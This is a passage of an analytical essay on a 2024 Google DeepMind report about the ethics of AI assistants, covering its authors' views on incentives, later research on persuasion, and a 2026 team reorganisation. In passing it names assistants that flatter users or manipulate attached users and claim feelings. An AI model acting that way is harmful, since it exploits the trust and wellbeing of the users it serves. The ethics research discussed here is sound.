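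Gabriel replied that the people who develop a technology learn early what it may become, and so have a responsibility to think through its possible futures. He conceded that a sycophantic assistant might look like a wonderful product, but didn't believe a company could build anything viable on it in the long term. This answer depends on what is good for users also being good for business. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues only partly supports that assumption. Relationship-seeking models lost much of their extra appeal over time, but a company can keep making money from people who want its product more while liking it less.

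Vallor, who doesn't work for Google, said more bluntly that the incentives in commercial AI are misaligned with the outcomes people want. She also said it is misleading to talk about what "we" should choose when a few governments and large corporations make most of the decisions. In her view, developers have duties of care to users and society but lack the incentives to act on them, and regulation or public resistance might have to create those incentives. She pointed to artists who refuse to work with anyone who uses AI, and to teachers who are organising to keep it out of their classrooms. She didn't want either group to succeed completely, because people would then lose tools that could help them, but she hoped the backlash would persuade companies to change.

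The two co-authors thus disagree about how the report could make a difference. Gabriel expects a lot from better-informed developers and from a public that asks for better technology, while Vallor thinks someone will have to apply pressure. The chapter on trust is closer to her position because it gives reasons to doubt voluntary commitments. By its reasoning, an ethics report gives users only weak evidence about the company that published it.

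In an essay introduced in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026), H. Mustafa Akyol argues that institutional pressure can turn philosophers employed by AI companies into "hinkers", who apply established frameworks instead of asking whether they are legitimate. He holds that audits and compliance procedures can't replace such questioning. He is criticising AI companies in general, but the criticism partly fits the chapter on relationships. Manzini and her co-authors explain at length how to keep a relationship with an assistant within acceptable limits, but they leave open, in a footnote, whether anyone ought to promote such relationships at all. Akyol would presumably want that question in the main text. However, they also argue for a duty of care that their own employer had not accepted in that form, and say that a company's internal safeguards are not enough to justify trust, two claims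 that people merely implementing a framework would have had little reason to make.

The report also acknowledges that it relied on experts more than on the people whose lives assistants will affect. Its 57 authors included outside academics from Oxford, Edinburgh, Delft and University College London, and outside researchers from a think tank at Georgetown University, but a wide range of disciplines does not replace consulting users. Vallor described how companies had put AI into schools and the arts without consulting the people who work there, and called for people to share in the decisions as well as the conversation, instead of getting "a voice, but not a say".

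That is a more demanding standard than the one in the chapters, which is only that developers involve users. If Luka had consulted its subscribers before it removed erotic role-play, it would have learned how much this would upset them, but it could still have gone ahead the same day. With a say in the decision, subscribers could have delayed the change or obtained something in return. The chapters don't explain who would give users that power.

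The recommendations are not binding. Gabriel told Hendrix that the next challenge was to move from "ethical foresight to ethical practice", which meant deriving practical guidelines from the research. Vallor looked to the history of medicine. Doctors now work with ethics committees and review procedures, and they regard colleagues who evade the rules as unfit for the profession. She didn't think AI could copy this model directly, because its supply chains are different and more complex.

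Her comparison exposes a gap in the chapter on relationships. Manzini and her co-authors borrow the duty of care from medicine and therapy, where professional bodies can stop someone from practising. Nobody can bar a product manager for designing an assistant to say that it missed its user. Without a similar sanction, whether companies meet the duty depends on their own goodwill.

### Later research

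The report had a forerunner at DeepMind, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues, including Gabriel, published in December 2021. That paper described 21 risks in six groups, one of which concerned conversation between people and machines. This group included the risk that users would rely too much on a system because it seemed human. The 2024 report developed that idea over several chapters and applied it to systems that act as well as talk.

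Manzini continued to work on related subjects. She co-wrote *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) with first author Seliem El-Sayed and others, including Akbulut, Keeling and Vallor. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information. It argues that efforts to reduce harm have focused too much on the outcomes of persuasion and too little on how it works. An assistant that manipulates someone into exercising more has still done something wrong. This distinction helps with a difficulty in the chapter on relationships, which discusses the risk of exploiting attached users but gives less attention to what counts as exploiting them.

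In August 2025, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and the sociologist James Evans published a comment in *Nature*, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. It reached a much larger scientific audience with the report's concerns about agents that act for people and form social bonds with them.

Google DeepMind still employs people to work on these questions. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* for 2026–27 lists Gabriel as leader of the company's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) says his post at Google DeepMind began in May 2026, and he has a book on the ethics of social AI under contract with Cambridge University Press. He lists human-AI relationships among his main subjects and calls himself a "congenital AI optimist", so his conclusions may differ from those of the 2024 chapters.

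Relationships with AI assistants are less visible as a subject in the essays the company publishes for a general audience. The DeepMind Institute, its outlet for writing about artificial general intelligence, listed five essays in September 2026. One was an introduction, and the others covered monitoring how AI systems reason, economic policy, utopian thinking and a framework for the most advanced AI. None was about relationships with assistants, though five essays are too few to infer much from about the company's priorities.

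### Influence on products

Google has used the research in its publicity. A blog post by Google Workspace, the division that sells its office software, introduced readers to an interview with Gabriel by the mathematician Hannah Fry, who hosts DeepMind's podcast. The post also promoted several products that can act on a user's behalf, including Deep Research, and presented ethics as part of making innovation "both bold and responsible". It is not evidence that Google's ethicists changed any of its products.

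A stronger case would need a design decision that someone at Google traced to the chapters. If a Google assistant states that it is an AI or refers a distressed user to a professional, it does what the chapters recommend, but the company could have chosen that behavior for legal reasons, in response to complaints, or to copy a competitor.

AnthroBench, the test of human-like behaviour, could provide some of the missing evidence. The Gemini model in its first results dates from February 2024, two months before the report, so those scores are of little use for judging the report's influence, but they do provide a baseline. If Gemini 4 made fewer claims to feelings or friendship on the same test, that would show that Google's models had moved in the direction the chapter recommends. Finding out why would also require comparing Gemini with its current rivals and asking the people who trained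 it.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In April 2024, the month the report came out, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said they would "be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), the company decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Its members were not necessarily the people who had joined DeepMind in 2024.

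Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the move after reviewing the internal email that announced it. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes her report, says the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

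The decision came after Google announced on 5 August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its Chief AI Architect, would also take charge of DeepMind and that his predecessor would move to a strategy role. It is unclear whether the two decisions are connected, or whether the second affected Gabriel's team or Manzini.

The move matters for their work in any case, because the chapters on relationships and anthropomorphism are about the psychological effects of chatbots. Those chapters call for tests before release. A team can't test an assistant it hasn't seen, so if the staff's worry about access is justified, Google might not be able to follow this advice.

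The move has a more complicated effect on the team's independence. The chapter on trust favours checks by people who didn't build the product, and the move puts the team further from Gemini's developers. But global affairs has its own interest in how governments and the public see the company. It would not welcome a finding that many users had become emotionally dependent on Gemini, and the researchers who made that finding would now report to the same organisation as Google's lobbyists.
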